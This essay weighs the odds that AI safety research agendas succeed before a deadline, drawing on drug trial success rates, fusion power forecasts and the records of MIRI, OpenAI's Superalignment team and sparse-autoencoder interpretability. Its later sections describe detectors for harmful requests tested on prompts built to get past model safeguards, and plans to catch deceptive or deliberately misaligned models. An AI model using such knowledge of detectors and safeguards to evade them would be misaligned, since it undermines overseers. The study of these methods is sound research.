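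Early results were much more encouraging than the approval rate. For 62 therapies with at least five animal studies each, 79% of the animal studies were positive, compared with 62% of the human studies and 50% of the randomised trials. Ineichen and colleagues lean towards the explanation that many animal experiments and early human trials are badly designed, which makes their results misleadingly positive. Many lack random assignment, or let the people measuring the results know who received the treatment. Another possible explanation is that regulators and large trials set standards that are too strict for useful treatments to meet.

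Effects are often smaller in people as well. In animal experiments with a cancer-killing virus, 80% to 100% of tumours regressed, compared with 0% to 24% in people. The more rigorous studies of this treatment found smaller effects. Test conditions can also be more favourable than real ones. Animals received drugs for cardiac arrest about 9.5 minutes after the heart stopped, while human patients received them after about 19.4 minutes. Researchers often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, although most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses.

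### From first human trial to approval

Drug companies test a new medicine in three phases. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II tests whether the drug works against a particular disease, and Phase III tests whether it works in larger groups and compares well with alternatives. A regulator then reviews the results. People in the industry commonly quote a 10% chance of getting from Phase I to approval, but careful estimates vary widely.

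Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, traced about 41,000 attempts by companies to develop a drug for a disease. A 2021 report by BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, covered the previous decade, and Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, extended the figures to 2023. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, compared the number of new ingredients that 18 large companies tested with the number approved. *A cross-sectional study on the first-in-human trials of anticancer drugs in Japan*, which is limited to cancer, also covers 261 first human trials in the United States.

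| Estimate | Period | All diseases | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, following each development path | 2000–2015 | 13.8% | 3.4% |
| Wong and colleagues, multiplying the phases | 2000–2015 | 6.9% | — |
| Wong and colleagues, each drug's main disease only | 2000–2015 | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| BIO | 2011–2020 | 7.9% | — |
| Chancellor | 2014–2023 | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Schuhmacher and colleagues | 2006–2022 | 14.3% | — |
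| First human trials of cancer drugs in the US | Begun 2007–2017 | — | 10.3% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what people count as an attempt. Suppose a company tries one drug against ten cancers and wins approval for one of them. The success rate is 100% if each drug counts as an attempt, but 10% if each use does. Companies often try a cancer drug for many uses, which helps to explain why Wong and colleagues found a success rate of 3.4% across all uses and 11.4% for main uses. The higher figure is more useful for judging whether a drug will ever help anybody, and the lower one for judging whether it will work against a particular cancer.

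The same researchers got both 13.8% and 6.9% from the same data because some records were missing. Suppose 100 drugs enter Phase II and 40 go on to Phase III, but the database lacks the Phase II records of 20 of those 40. Counting only the recorded moves gives 80 drugs entering and 20 advancing, a pass rate of 25% instead of 40%. Repeating this at each phase and multiplying the results makes the error larger. For the higher figure, Wong and colleagues assumed that a drug in Phase III must have passed Phase II, even if the record was missing.

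Schuhmacher and colleagues' headline approval rate of 14.3% can mislead because it is an average that gives each company equal weight. Novo Nordisk, with six approvals from 29 ingredients, counts as much as Pfizer, with 27 from 234. Pooling all the companies gives 274 approvals from 2,092 ingredients, or 13.1%. The researchers also divided the approvals in a period by the ingredients companies tested in that period, although drugs that entered trials in 2021 had little chance of approval by 2022.

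Unresolved outcomes are a much bigger problem in the cancer trials. Of the 261 that began in the United States, 27 led to approval and 7 to withdrawal, while the other 227 drugs were still in development or had an unknown status. Dividing by all 261 gives a success rate of 10.3%, which can only rise as more drugs are approved. Ignoring the unresolved drugs would give an implausibly high rate of 79%. People who judge AI safety research only by agendas that have clearly succeeded or failed could make a similar mistake.

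Success rates can fall without drugs getting worse. BIO's figure dropped from 9.6% for 2006–2015 to 7.9%. David Thomas, BIO's vice president of industry research, attributed the drop to small firms, which were developing more of the drugs and were willing to disclose early failures. Chancellor points out that companies now often look for signs of benefit in Phase I and abandon weak drugs then to avoid the cost of larger trials. The Phase I pass rate fell from more than 75% in 2006–2008 to less than 40% in 2021–2023. Better Phase I screening should have raised the pass rates in Phases II and III, but those fell too.

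Drug failure rates have been fairly stable over the long term. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, found that between 80% and 91% of drugs entering human trials had failed in every period since the 1960s. They attributed 77% of failures to biology, such as a drug being unsafe or ineffective, and the rest to business or undisclosed reasons. They want non-animal methods to replace animal tests, and the 77% figure supports their case. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled*, reports that overall success rates in 2025 were unchanged from 2024.

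### What each test adds

Chancellor's figures show how a drug's prospects improve as it passes each test. A drug entering Phase I has a 47.3% chance of passing it. The chances of passing the later stages are 28.0% for Phase II, 55.0% for Phase III and 91.8% for the regulator's review. Its chance of approval is therefore

47.3% × 28.0% × 55.0% × 91.8% = 6.7%.

Passing Phase I removes the first number from the product and leaves 14.1%. Passing Phase II then raises the chance to 50.5%.

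| Test | Chance of approval before it | Chance of approval after a pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 6.7% | 14.1% | 2.3 |
| Phase II | 14.1% | 50.5% | 6.2 |
| Phase III | 50.5% | 91.8% | 11 |

Each likelihood ratio compares how often drugs that will win approval pass a phase with how often drugs that won't win approval pass it. In this calculation, all the drugs that will win approval pass Phase II, as do about 16% of the drugs that reach Phase II but never win approval, so the ratio is 100 divided by 16, or roughly 6.2. About 44% of the eventual failures pass Phase I, so passing it is much weaker evidence that a drug will be approved.

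A Phase II pass is therefore about as informative as the demanding AI trial imagined earlier, with its likelihood ratio of 6, but the drug still has only an even chance of approval because it started from a low base. Passing a test that most AI safety methods can pass justifies a smaller update, as passing Phase I does for a drug. An agenda without any trial result doesn't justify even the 6.7%, because that figure covers only drugs that somebody chose to test in people. In Ineichen and colleagues' sample, 5% of all therapies won approval, compared with about 10% of the half that reached a human study.

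### Cancer as a goal

The success rates of single drugs don't measure a whole field's chance of reaching its goal. In December 1971 President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, which gave the National Cancer Institute more money and independence. Some campaigners had hoped for a cure by the country's bicentennial in 1976. In 2003 the institute's director, Andrew von Eschenbach, set the goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015, but cancer killed almost 600,000 Americans that year.

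Even the cancer death rate showed no clear progress for a long time. Adjusted for the ageing of the population, it rose from about 200 deaths a year per 100,000 people in 1970 to about 215 in 1991, and was back to about 200 in 2000. By 2023 it had fallen to about 142, a third below its peak. The American Cancer Society estimated that the decline since 1991 had prevented nearly five million deaths. The society had aimed to halve the death rate between 1990 and 2015, but it fell by about a quarter.

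New medicines, some of them spectacular, contributed to this, but much of the gain came from elsewhere. Researchers at the National Cancer Institute estimated in 2024 that prevention, screening and treatment had averted 5.9 million deaths from five common cancers between 1975 and 2020, with prevention and screening accounting for about 80% of them. The largest contribution came from people giving up smoking or never starting.

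The 1971 promise of a cure was far too hopeful, but it would also have been a serious mistake to conclude from the missed deadlines that nothing could be done. Just as fewer smokers meant fewer cancer deaths, rules about when companies may deploy dangerous AI systems, or better computer security, could lower the risk of catastrophe even if every celebrated technical agenda failed. Such measures depend much less on researchers having a clever idea.

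Partial success, however, is easier to measure for cancer than for extinction risk. If the cancer death rate falls by a third, many people live who would have died, and statisticians can count the deaths avoided. Reducing the probability of human extinction by a third would be just as real a gain, but it wouldn't appear in mortality data because extinction either happens or doesn't. Researchers would therefore find it much harder to learn which of their efforts had worked.

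### How far the comparison applies to AI safety

Candidates don't always enter medical trials on merit. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a study of 1,026 acute stroke treatments that researchers had tried in animals. The treatments that went on to human trials had reduced brain damage in animals by about as much as those that didn't. If AI companies chose safety methods for large trials in the same way, a method might be chosen because it had a famous advocate or a low price. Being chosen would then be weak evidence of the method's quality, though passing the trial would still be informative.

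Some dangers can't appear in the test system at all. Ineichen and colleagues mention natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug that worked well in both animals and people. The animal studies missed a severe side effect because it comes from a virus that rodents don't carry. Trials on small AI models can similarly miss problems that arise only in models that can recognise a test. AI researchers do have the advantage that they can often rerun an experiment within weeks and inspect everything inside the system, which no doctor can do with a patient. But their experiments measure behaviour in tests, while a medical trial can measure directly whether patients survive.

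Medicine also yields new drugs despite poor odds because researchers make thousands of attempts. Chancellor's ten-year sample contains 10,954 attempts to develop a drug for a disease. According to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), companies launched 79 new medicines worldwide in 2025 and 388 over five years. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, 100 attempts have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one success, while five have a 23% chance. There are far fewer serious agendas for controlling advanced AI than drugs in development, and those agendas share deadlines and technical assumptions.

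A few large successes can also matter more than a high success rate. Of the 18 companies that Schuhmacher and colleagues studied, AbbVie had the lowest approval rate, at 8.1%, but its drug Humira brought in nearly $200 billion between 2002 and 2023. A single excellent safety method could matter as much if it were ready before AI became dangerous. But a pharmaceutical company can survive a series of failures before it succeeds, whereas humanity might not get a second attempt after losing control of AI.

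The success rate also depends on what counts as a success. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reviews 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in small rodents, about 20% of which led to human trials. Among 83 drugs with known outcomes, only three were new drugs that regulators approved for the condition studied. Four more were successes with caveats, and another 29, including statins and the antibiotic minocycline, had approval for some other use. The success rate is 4% if only the three clear cases count, and 43% if all 36 do.

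A similar choice will arise with Scientist AI. LawZero's guardrail might help block dangerous answers from ordinary models without ever providing the guarantee that made Bengio hopeful. LawZero could fairly call that a success, but it would reduce the risk of losing control less than the original proposal was meant to. Adoption by AI companies would also be a success for the agenda, but only weak evidence that anyone was safer. A drug company generally has to show regulators that its product works before selling it, while an AI company can adopt a safety method that nobody has shown to work on its most advanced models.

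AI might raise the success rate of research, which would make old base rates too pessimistic. Medicine offers an early test. Roland reports that small companies using AI in development recently got 75% of their drugs through Phase I, well above the rate for similar companies that didn't use it. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review, puts the Phase I rate for AI-discovered molecules at nearly 90%. Both sources found no improvement in Phase II, which tests whether a drug works. One suggested reason is that most AI projects have so far focused on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely.

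If AI raised the Phase I pass rate in Chancellor's pipeline from 47.3% to 75% and changed nothing else, the chance of approval would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%. That would be a substantial improvement for the industry, but about nine in ten drugs would still fail. The samples are small, and Roland had too few Phase III results to analyse. AI may yet improve the later stages. In safety research, the corresponding worry is that AI will help people produce many more plausible proposals without making a larger share of them work.

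Even successful medical research often takes a decade or more. BIO found that successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from Phase I to approval. For Ineichen and colleagues' therapies, the median time from the first animal experiment to approval was ten years, but that covers only the few that were approved, one of which took 34 years. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites a median of 24 years between a basic discovery and a highly cited human study, among discoveries that led to one.

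Most of these successes would come too late to affect an estimate of risk over the next ten years. If half of the therapies that eventually win approval take more than ten years, a 5% chance of eventual approval is only a 2.5% chance of approval within ten years. AI safety methods could move faster because researchers don't have to wait years for patients to recover or die. But AI systems, unlike the human body, are changing quickly, so a method that works on this year's models may need another trial on next year's.

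## What fusion forecasts show about timing

Physicists have been trying since the early 1950s to get electricity from fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei that powers the Sun, but no fusion plant has yet supplied a grid. Fusion researchers therefore have no past successes from which to estimate how long success usually takes, while medical researchers have hundreds of successful treatments to count. Fusion experiments have improved enormously, and many physicists remain sure that fusion will work one day. They may be right even though the dates they gave were wrong.

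### Forecasts since 1955

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that fusion would provide useful electricity by 1975. Time reported that some scientists there thought him highly optimistic, while he considered the date conservative. At the next conference a reporter asked how much longer it would take, and he replied, "Twenty minus two," according to Modern Power Systems.

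Other forecasts followed. ITER's *When fusion was almost there* quotes Amasa Bishop, who directed the American programme in the 1950s. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) traces the official American target dates, and *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) adds some later ones.

| Year | Who | Forecast or target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
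| 1955 | Homi Bhabha | Useful electricity by 1975 | None |
| 1950s | Amasa Bishop | A full-scale power-producing device in a decade or two | None |
| 1967 | US Atomic Energy Commission | Proof of scientific feasibility by about 1978 | First energy gain in 2022 |
| 1976 | US fusion planners | Demonstration reactor in 1998, with enough money | None |
| 1980 | US Congress | Demonstration reactor in 2000 | None |
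| 1990 | Panel advising the US Department of Energy | Demonstration plant in 2025 | None |
| By 2004 | US National Ignition Facility | Ignition around 2010 | 2022 |

Nothing in the table happened on time, but people remember bold predictions better than cautious ones. *Harnessing H-Power* records that in the same week as Bhabha's speech, Sir John Cockcroft, who ran Britain's atomic research centre at Harwell, told reporters that nobody could forecast how or when fusion would be harnessed. The audit office of the American Congress warned that fusion would not solve the country's near- or mid-term energy problems (GAO, 1979). The following year, Congress passed its law aiming for a reactor by 2000.

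Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) come closest to a systematic review in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*. They collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 and fitted curves to the predicted waits for fusion power. They estimate that scientists thought the first plant to supply a grid was 19.3 years away in 1993, 28.3 in 2003, 27.8 in 2013 and 17.8 in 2023, which puts the expected dates at about 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041. The expected date therefore moved back almost thirty years between 1993 and 2013, and was about the same in 2023 as in 2013.

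If forecasts were accurate, the predicted wait for fusion would shorten by ten years every decade. When Takeda and colleagues fitted straight lines to the whole period, the wait shortened by only 2.5 years a decade for a demonstration plant and 4.3 for a commercial one, and neither trend was statistically significant. They conclude that fusion is progressing faster and faster. But their review measures opinion, and only roughly. About a dozen of the 45 entries are versions of the joke that fusion is always 30, 40 or 50 years away. One is a book written to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away, which Takeda and colleagues counted as a forecast of 50 years. They also treated "at least 25 years" as 25. Gizmodo notes that Takeda is also chief strategist of a fusion start-up.

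Drawing on 60 years in the field, Turchi (2022) describes a different pattern in *Fusion power's future*: the expected wait for a reactor grew as the research programmes aged. It was 10 years when the programmes were 10 years old, 20 years when they were 20, and 30 years when they were 30.

### The 1976 plan and its budget

Fusion researchers accused of making false promises can reasonably reply that their dates assumed funding they never received. The best evidence for this is the Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). The planners described five levels of effort, which they called Logics, and estimated a separate date for a demonstration reactor under each. The costs below are in 1978 dollars and cover the period from 1978 until that reactor starts up.

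| Logic | Demonstration reactor | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| I: level-of-effort research | Perhaps never | Not given |
| II: moderately expanding | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III: aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV: accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V: maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

A slower programme would have cost less each year but not in total, because its staff and laboratories would have needed funding for longer.

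Congress provided about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars from 1978 to 1998, according to Rowberg's annual figures, or 29% of what Logic III required. Even Logic II would have needed about $11 billion by then. The gap widened over time, and in 1995 the programme got the equivalent of about $170 million, when Logic III called for just over $1 billion. Spending was well below the level at which the planners expected a reactor early this century. They had warned that a practical system might never be built under Logic I.

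Politicians knew about the condition. Congress set 2000 as the target in a 1980 law but never appropriated the money to meet it. The U.S. Department of Energy (1985) replaced the plan aimed at 2000, saying there was now "less urgency". Two years later the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found that existing budgets were too small to meet even the department's goal of judging fusion's feasibility early in the 21st century, according to an extract in The Scientist.

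Because the programme never got the planned funding, the missed date of 1998 is weak evidence about whether the planners understood the engineering. It doesn't show that they were right either. Dean, who compares the planned and actual budgets, led the planning himself. Even with full funding, the plan allowed the Logic III reactor to slip from 1998 to 2004 if the physics results in 1979 were unclear and the programme waited for better ones.

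Projects that did get built also fell short or ran late. Congress funded the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), expecting it to show that fusion could release as much energy as it took to heat the fuel. By 2000, the best tokamaks had reached about 60% of that level. The National Ignition Facility achieved ignition twelve years later than planned.

Slow progress also made the programme harder to fund, which slowed it further. Rowberg thinks support in Congress began to fall when members realised in the 1980s that a commercial plant was still several decades away.

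A forecast that assumes a level of funding can help a government decide how much to spend, but predicting when fusion will arrive also requires estimating how likely that funding is. If a reactor by 2000 was 70% likely with full funding, and full funding was 10% likely, the chance of getting both was 7%. Bengio's timetable for Scientist AI needs the same adjustment for the chance of funding, because he expects a full-scale model to cost billions of dollars that nobody has yet promised.

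### What the experiments achieved

Fusion fuel has to be hot enough for its nuclei to collide hard, dense enough for them to collide often, and able to hold its heat for long enough. Physicists multiply the density, temperature and confinement time into a single measure called the triple product. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) compiles it for decades of experiments, and *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) updates the record.

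The main line of research uses tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that hold the fuel in a magnetic field. In 1969 the Soviet T-3 held 2.25 × 10¹⁹ particles per cubic metre at 0.3 kiloelectronvolts (about 3.5 million degrees Celsius) with a confinement time of 0.003 seconds. Its triple product was

2.25 × 10¹⁹ × 0.3 × 0.003 = 2.0 × 10¹⁶.

In 1995 TFTR reached 7.9 × 10²⁰, about 40,000 times as much. Its fuel was three times as dense and more than 140 times as hot, and it held its heat more than 90 times as long.

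By 1995, the triple product had doubled about every 20 months for 26 years. Extending that trend would have predicted 7.4 × 10²¹, the value planned for the international experiment ITER, by around 2000. But no tokamak had beaten TFTR's record by 2025. Each big gain had needed a bigger machine, so the trend depended on continued funding, and governments stopped building bigger machines.

The triple product can also make an experiment look closer to breakeven than it is. Wurzel and Hsu point out that extra density can make up for a shorter confinement time, but neither density nor confinement time can make up for fuel that is too cold. One American experiment exceeded 10²¹, roughly the level at which a tokamak would break even, but at a temperature of only 2.6 kiloelectronvolts, while that breakeven level assumes about 20.

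On 5 December 2022, an experiment at the National Ignition Facility, which fires lasers at a tiny capsule of fuel, became the first controlled experiment to release more fusion energy than the lasers delivered. The ratio of energy released to energy delivered was 1.5, and in April 2025 the facility reached 4.13. The 2022 result was a breakthrough because it settled whether such a gain was possible, a question that had been open for seventy years.

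However, the ratio counts only the laser light that reaches the target. In 2022 that was about 2 megajoules, and the fuel released about 3, but the laser had drawn roughly 300 from the grid. The fuel therefore released about 1% as much energy as the laser drew, before any losses in converting heat to electricity. A power plant would also have to fire its laser several times a second, which this one was not designed to do. The Belfer Center has published a sceptical note arguing that the facility's results are much further from a practical power source than those of the best tokamaks.

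In 1999 a task force advising the American energy secretary said that the central scientific question in fusion "can and will be solved". The question was whether a fusion reaction with enough net gain to be commercially attractive can be sustained and controlled. Results since then make the prediction look better, but the task force gave no date, so the prediction would have been no use to anyone with a deadline.

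### ITER and the private companies

ITER, which is under construction in France, is meant to show that a tokamak can produce far more fusion power than it takes to heat the fuel. It won't generate electricity. The project began in 1985, and three of its schedules show how the dates have moved.

| Schedule | First operation | Operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for a power plant |
|---|---|---|
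| Before 2016 | 2020 | — |
| 2016 | December 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

A report carried by Energy Bulletin noted that the 2016 schedule came with a request for another €4 billion. Nuclear News' *ITER leaders propose a decade of work before D-D operations in 2035* (2024) describes the replacement schedule, and Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* gives the current dates.

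The first column makes the latest delay look worse than it is. The 2025 milestone was a brief low-power test, whereas in 2034 ITER is supposed to start up as a more complete machine. According to Nuclear Engineering International, meeting the old date would have meant running it with known defects. The start of operation with deuterium and tritium slipped by four years over a period of eight years, and that delay matters more. A shortage of money doesn't explain all of it, since a presentation by Becoulet, of ITER, lists late deliveries, poor quality, trouble with the regulator, Covid and "unrealistic plans".

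Private companies hope to be much quicker. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a compact tokamak called SPARC, which Wurzel and Hsu listed in August 2025 as projected for 2027. Its design figures multiply to a triple product of 6.2 × 10²¹, close to ITER's, and on that schedule it would reach that level twelve years sooner. Takeda and colleagues cite a 2022 industry survey in which three out of four companies expected fusion power generation in the 2030s. Their collection also includes a 2016 article that put commercial fusion electricity "probably still 10 years away", and in late 2026 nobody is selling any. SPARC will test the companies' optimism much better than their announcements do, because its results can be compared with its design figures.

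### A success after long doubt

Fusion is not typical of every long research programme. In 1916 Albert Einstein predicted gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space, but he later doubted that they existed. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them, but other laboratories couldn't reproduce his result. The American observatory LIGO searched from 2002 to 2010 and found nothing. After an upgrade, it detected waves from two colliding black holes in September 2015.

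Sceptics who thought that nobody would ever detect gravitational waves were wrong, but some believers were also wrong about the date. Kip Thorne, one of LIGO's founders, bet a fellow astrophysicist that the first detection would come before 2000, and lost. The delay did the science no lasting harm, because black holes will go on colliding. A fusion reactor that arrives in 2060 could likewise still supply electricity for centuries. But a method for controlling advanced AI is of little use if it arrives after people have lost control.

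### The chance of success in time

Suppose a safety agenda has an 80% chance of working eventually. If it does work, the median wait is 20 years, with a quarter of the possible successes arriving within 10 years and a quarter taking more than 40. These waits are assumptions, chosen to leave room for both a quick success and a very late one. A lognormal distribution, a standard curve for waits that can run very long, fits them. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the share of successes that arrive within five years is

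Φ(ln(5/20) / 1.03) = 8.9%.

The chance of success within five years is therefore 80% × 8.9%, or about 7%. The table gives the result for other waits and deadlines, assuming the same 80% chance of eventual success and the same relative spread.

| Median wait if it works | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 40% | 60% | 73% |
| 10 years | 20% | 40% | 60% |
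| 20 years | 7% | 20% | 40% |
| 40 years | 2% | 7% | 20% |

In the first worked example above, a method that was ready in time had a 50% chance of adoption and would then remove 16 points of risk, so it would reduce risk by 8 points on average. Someone who used the 80% figure but ignored the deadline would expect risk to fall by 6.4 points. With a five-year deadline and a 20-year median, the expected fall is under 0.6 points.

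Missing an early deadline is also weak evidence that an idea will never work. Five years without success lowers an 80% chance of eventual success only to 78%. Much longer waits are stronger evidence. Someone who in 1955 gave fusion an 80% chance of eventually working, with a median wait of 20 years, as Bhabha might have done, should be down to about 30% by 2026 if they have learned only that it hasn't happened yet. The laboratory results are a good reason for a higher estimate.

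When a research agenda has a deadline, how long success takes can matter much more than whether the idea is sound. Making eventual success certain would raise the chance of success within five years only from 7% to 9%, while halving the median wait to 10 years would raise it to 20%. AI might shorten the wait by speeding up the research, but it could also bring the deadline closer.

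## What became of earlier AI alignment agendas

Earlier alignment agendas are the closest comparison for a new one because, unlike drugs or fusion reactors, they share its subject and often its researchers. But there are few of them, and their results are much harder to count than drug approvals. The table covers five well-known agendas. It leaves out many smaller ones and gives no outcome for Safeguarded AI, a British government programme.

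| Agenda | Begun | Stated goal | What it delivered | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations (MIRI) | 2013 | A theory of goals and reasoning that would make advanced AI possible to align | Theorems and clearer statements of open problems | MIRI let the team go in 2024; some members work independently |
| Superalignment (OpenAI) | 2023 | Solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years | A paper on weaker models supervising stronger ones | OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 |
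| Ambitious mechanistic interpretability | About 2020 | Reverse-engineer neural networks completely | A partial understanding of some models, and some useful tools | Google DeepMind's team has chosen narrower aims; other groups continue |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | 2024 | AI with mathematical guarantees of safety | — | — |
| Human-feedback training | 2017 | Teach AI what people want when nobody can write it as a formula | A standard method for training chatbots | Widely used, but not a solution for superintelligence |

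### Agent foundations

MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that such an AI would also be more moral. Yudkowsky, one of the founders, concluded that this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 it mainly researched agent foundations. Standard theories of rational choice describe an agent that stands outside the world and has unlimited time to think. MIRI wanted a theory for real AIs, which are part of the world, can alter themselves and have to act before they have worked everything out. A research guide by Soares, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence*, connects this work to the practical goals of building an AI that learns what people value and one that lets people correct it.

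The best-known result was logical induction, a method published in 2016 for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It was real progress on a hard question about reasoning, but the method needs far too much computing power to be practical, and it doesn't provide a way to align an AI.

In 2017 MIRI moved much of its effort to a different, more engineering-heavy programme, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had largely failed. MIRI was still pursuing agent foundations, though some readers took his statement as a verdict on that work. It let the agent foundations team go only in 2024. By then its priority was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and its leaders had too little hope in agent foundations to keep paying for it.

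MIRI made its decision partly because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before AI became dangerous. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast put human-level AI nine years away. Nobody had shown that the theory was impossible, and its defenders still think people will need it, especially if a ban allows more time or AI systems can help finish the work. MIRI's decision is therefore stronger evidence that the theory would come too late than that it can't be found.

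### Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company admitted that it had no way to control AI much smarter than humans. It set a goal of solving the core technical challenges in four years and promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the work.

OpenAI planned to build an AI alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on a huge scale to do the remaining alignment research. Before relying on it, the team would search its behaviour and internal workings for problems. It would also deliberately train some models to be misaligned, to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI would count a solution as successful only if it came with evidence that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers.

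The team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining 25 or so people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team, who said that it never received anything close to the promised share and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. Fortune (2024) listed eight more departures from OpenAI by August, including that of cofounder John Schulman.

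OpenAI's promise was so vague that it's hard to say exactly when the company broke it. One of Kahn's sources said the team was never told whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until a large final instalment. In the last case, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing for three years without breaking the promise. Someone who lowered their risk estimate in July 2023 because of the 20% was relying on a number that even the team couldn't interpret.

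The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a less powerful model to control a more powerful one, a small version of the problem people would face with superintelligence. According to one source, a lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who ran OpenAI, replied to Leike's public criticism by saying they wanted to put more effort into testing the models OpenAI was building and less into theoretical methods for future ones.

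The team had less than a quarter of its planned time and far less computing power than it expected, so, as with the 1976 fusion plan, the outcome is weak evidence about the technical idea. It is better evidence about funding, because the company had publicly called the problem vital but kept up the effort for less than a year. A promise of resources from an AI developer should therefore raise an agenda's estimated chance of success by less than the resources themselves would.

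### A public forecast

On the day OpenAI announced the team, NMorrison (2023), a user of the forecasting site Metaculus, opened the question *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, with a deadline of 30 June 2027. The forecast was 1% in both September 2025 (215 forecasters) and June 2026 (218 forecasters). OpenAI had already disbanded the team by then, so these figures don't show how hopeful forecasters were at the start or how much they reacted to its end.

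Some evidence suggests people were more hopeful in 2023. Shortly after the announcement, traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, gave the team a roughly 15% chance of succeeding by its own judgment. The superforecasters who rated the Metaculus question that July expected its answer to tell them little about extinction risk, as described earlier. The fall from 15% to 1% doesn't measure a change of mind, because different people were answering different questions on the two sites.

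The Metaculus question also depends on an announcement by OpenAI. OpenAI could announce a solution that doesn't work, or another group could find one that does. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that anybody solves the problem by the deadline, a 20% chance that the solver would be OpenAI, and a 50% chance that OpenAI would then say so in time. Leaving out false announcements, their forecast should be 10% × 20% × 50%, or 1%. Someone else could also forecast 1% because they think the problem is almost certainly unsolvable by 2027 but that OpenAI might exaggerate. A 1% forecast is good evidence that few people expect OpenAI to declare success by the deadline, but it is not an estimate of the chance that alignment research succeeds.

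In the Manifold market *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research*, users bet on whether the project would produce a breakthrough before 2027 as important for alignment as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was for machine learning. The market resolved to "no" in May 2024, more than two and a half years early, because its rules counted the team's dissolution as a failure. That was reasonable for a bet about a project, but anyone who used the result to calculate how often alignment ideas work would be treating a management decision as a scientific finding.

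### Interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a neural network produces its answers. The most ambitious of them hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks. If they could read everything a model was computing, they could find any plan to deceive them.

One obstacle is that a network doesn't store its concepts separately. As a language model reads a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and many concepts overlap in the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate them. It learns a large dictionary of patterns and represents each set of activations as a combination of just a few. Ideally, each pattern matches a concept a person could name. The technique attracted much interest after promising early results in 2023, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on it.

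In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who belonged to that team, tested autoencoders on a practical task, detecting when a user was asking a model for something harmful. If an autoencoder had found the model's real concepts, a detector that used only a few of them should ignore accidental details of the training examples and work well on unfamiliar prompts. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which used different tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. The prompts also included decoys, which might ask the model to count the words in a harmful request (in training) or repeat the request in capitals (in the test).

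The autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method, a linear probe, which learns how much weight to give each activation. The probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single autoencoder pattern couldn't fit even the training examples. A detector that used about 20 patterns could fit them, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The probe also did worse when it was given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder was losing information needed for the task.

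Smith and colleagues didn't think this result alone was enough to change direction. They were more concerned that several other groups had found negative results, while convincing successes were rare. If autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't have been so hard to find tasks on which they beat simple methods. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that adding autoencoders to a set of simple detectors brought no consistent improvement. More recently, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

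One critic questioned whether the harmful-request test was fair, arguing that it mainly tested the assumption that detectors built from a few understandable concepts cope better with new situations. If that assumption was already doubtful, the failure is weaker evidence against autoencoders, but the 9% result doesn't depend on that assumption.

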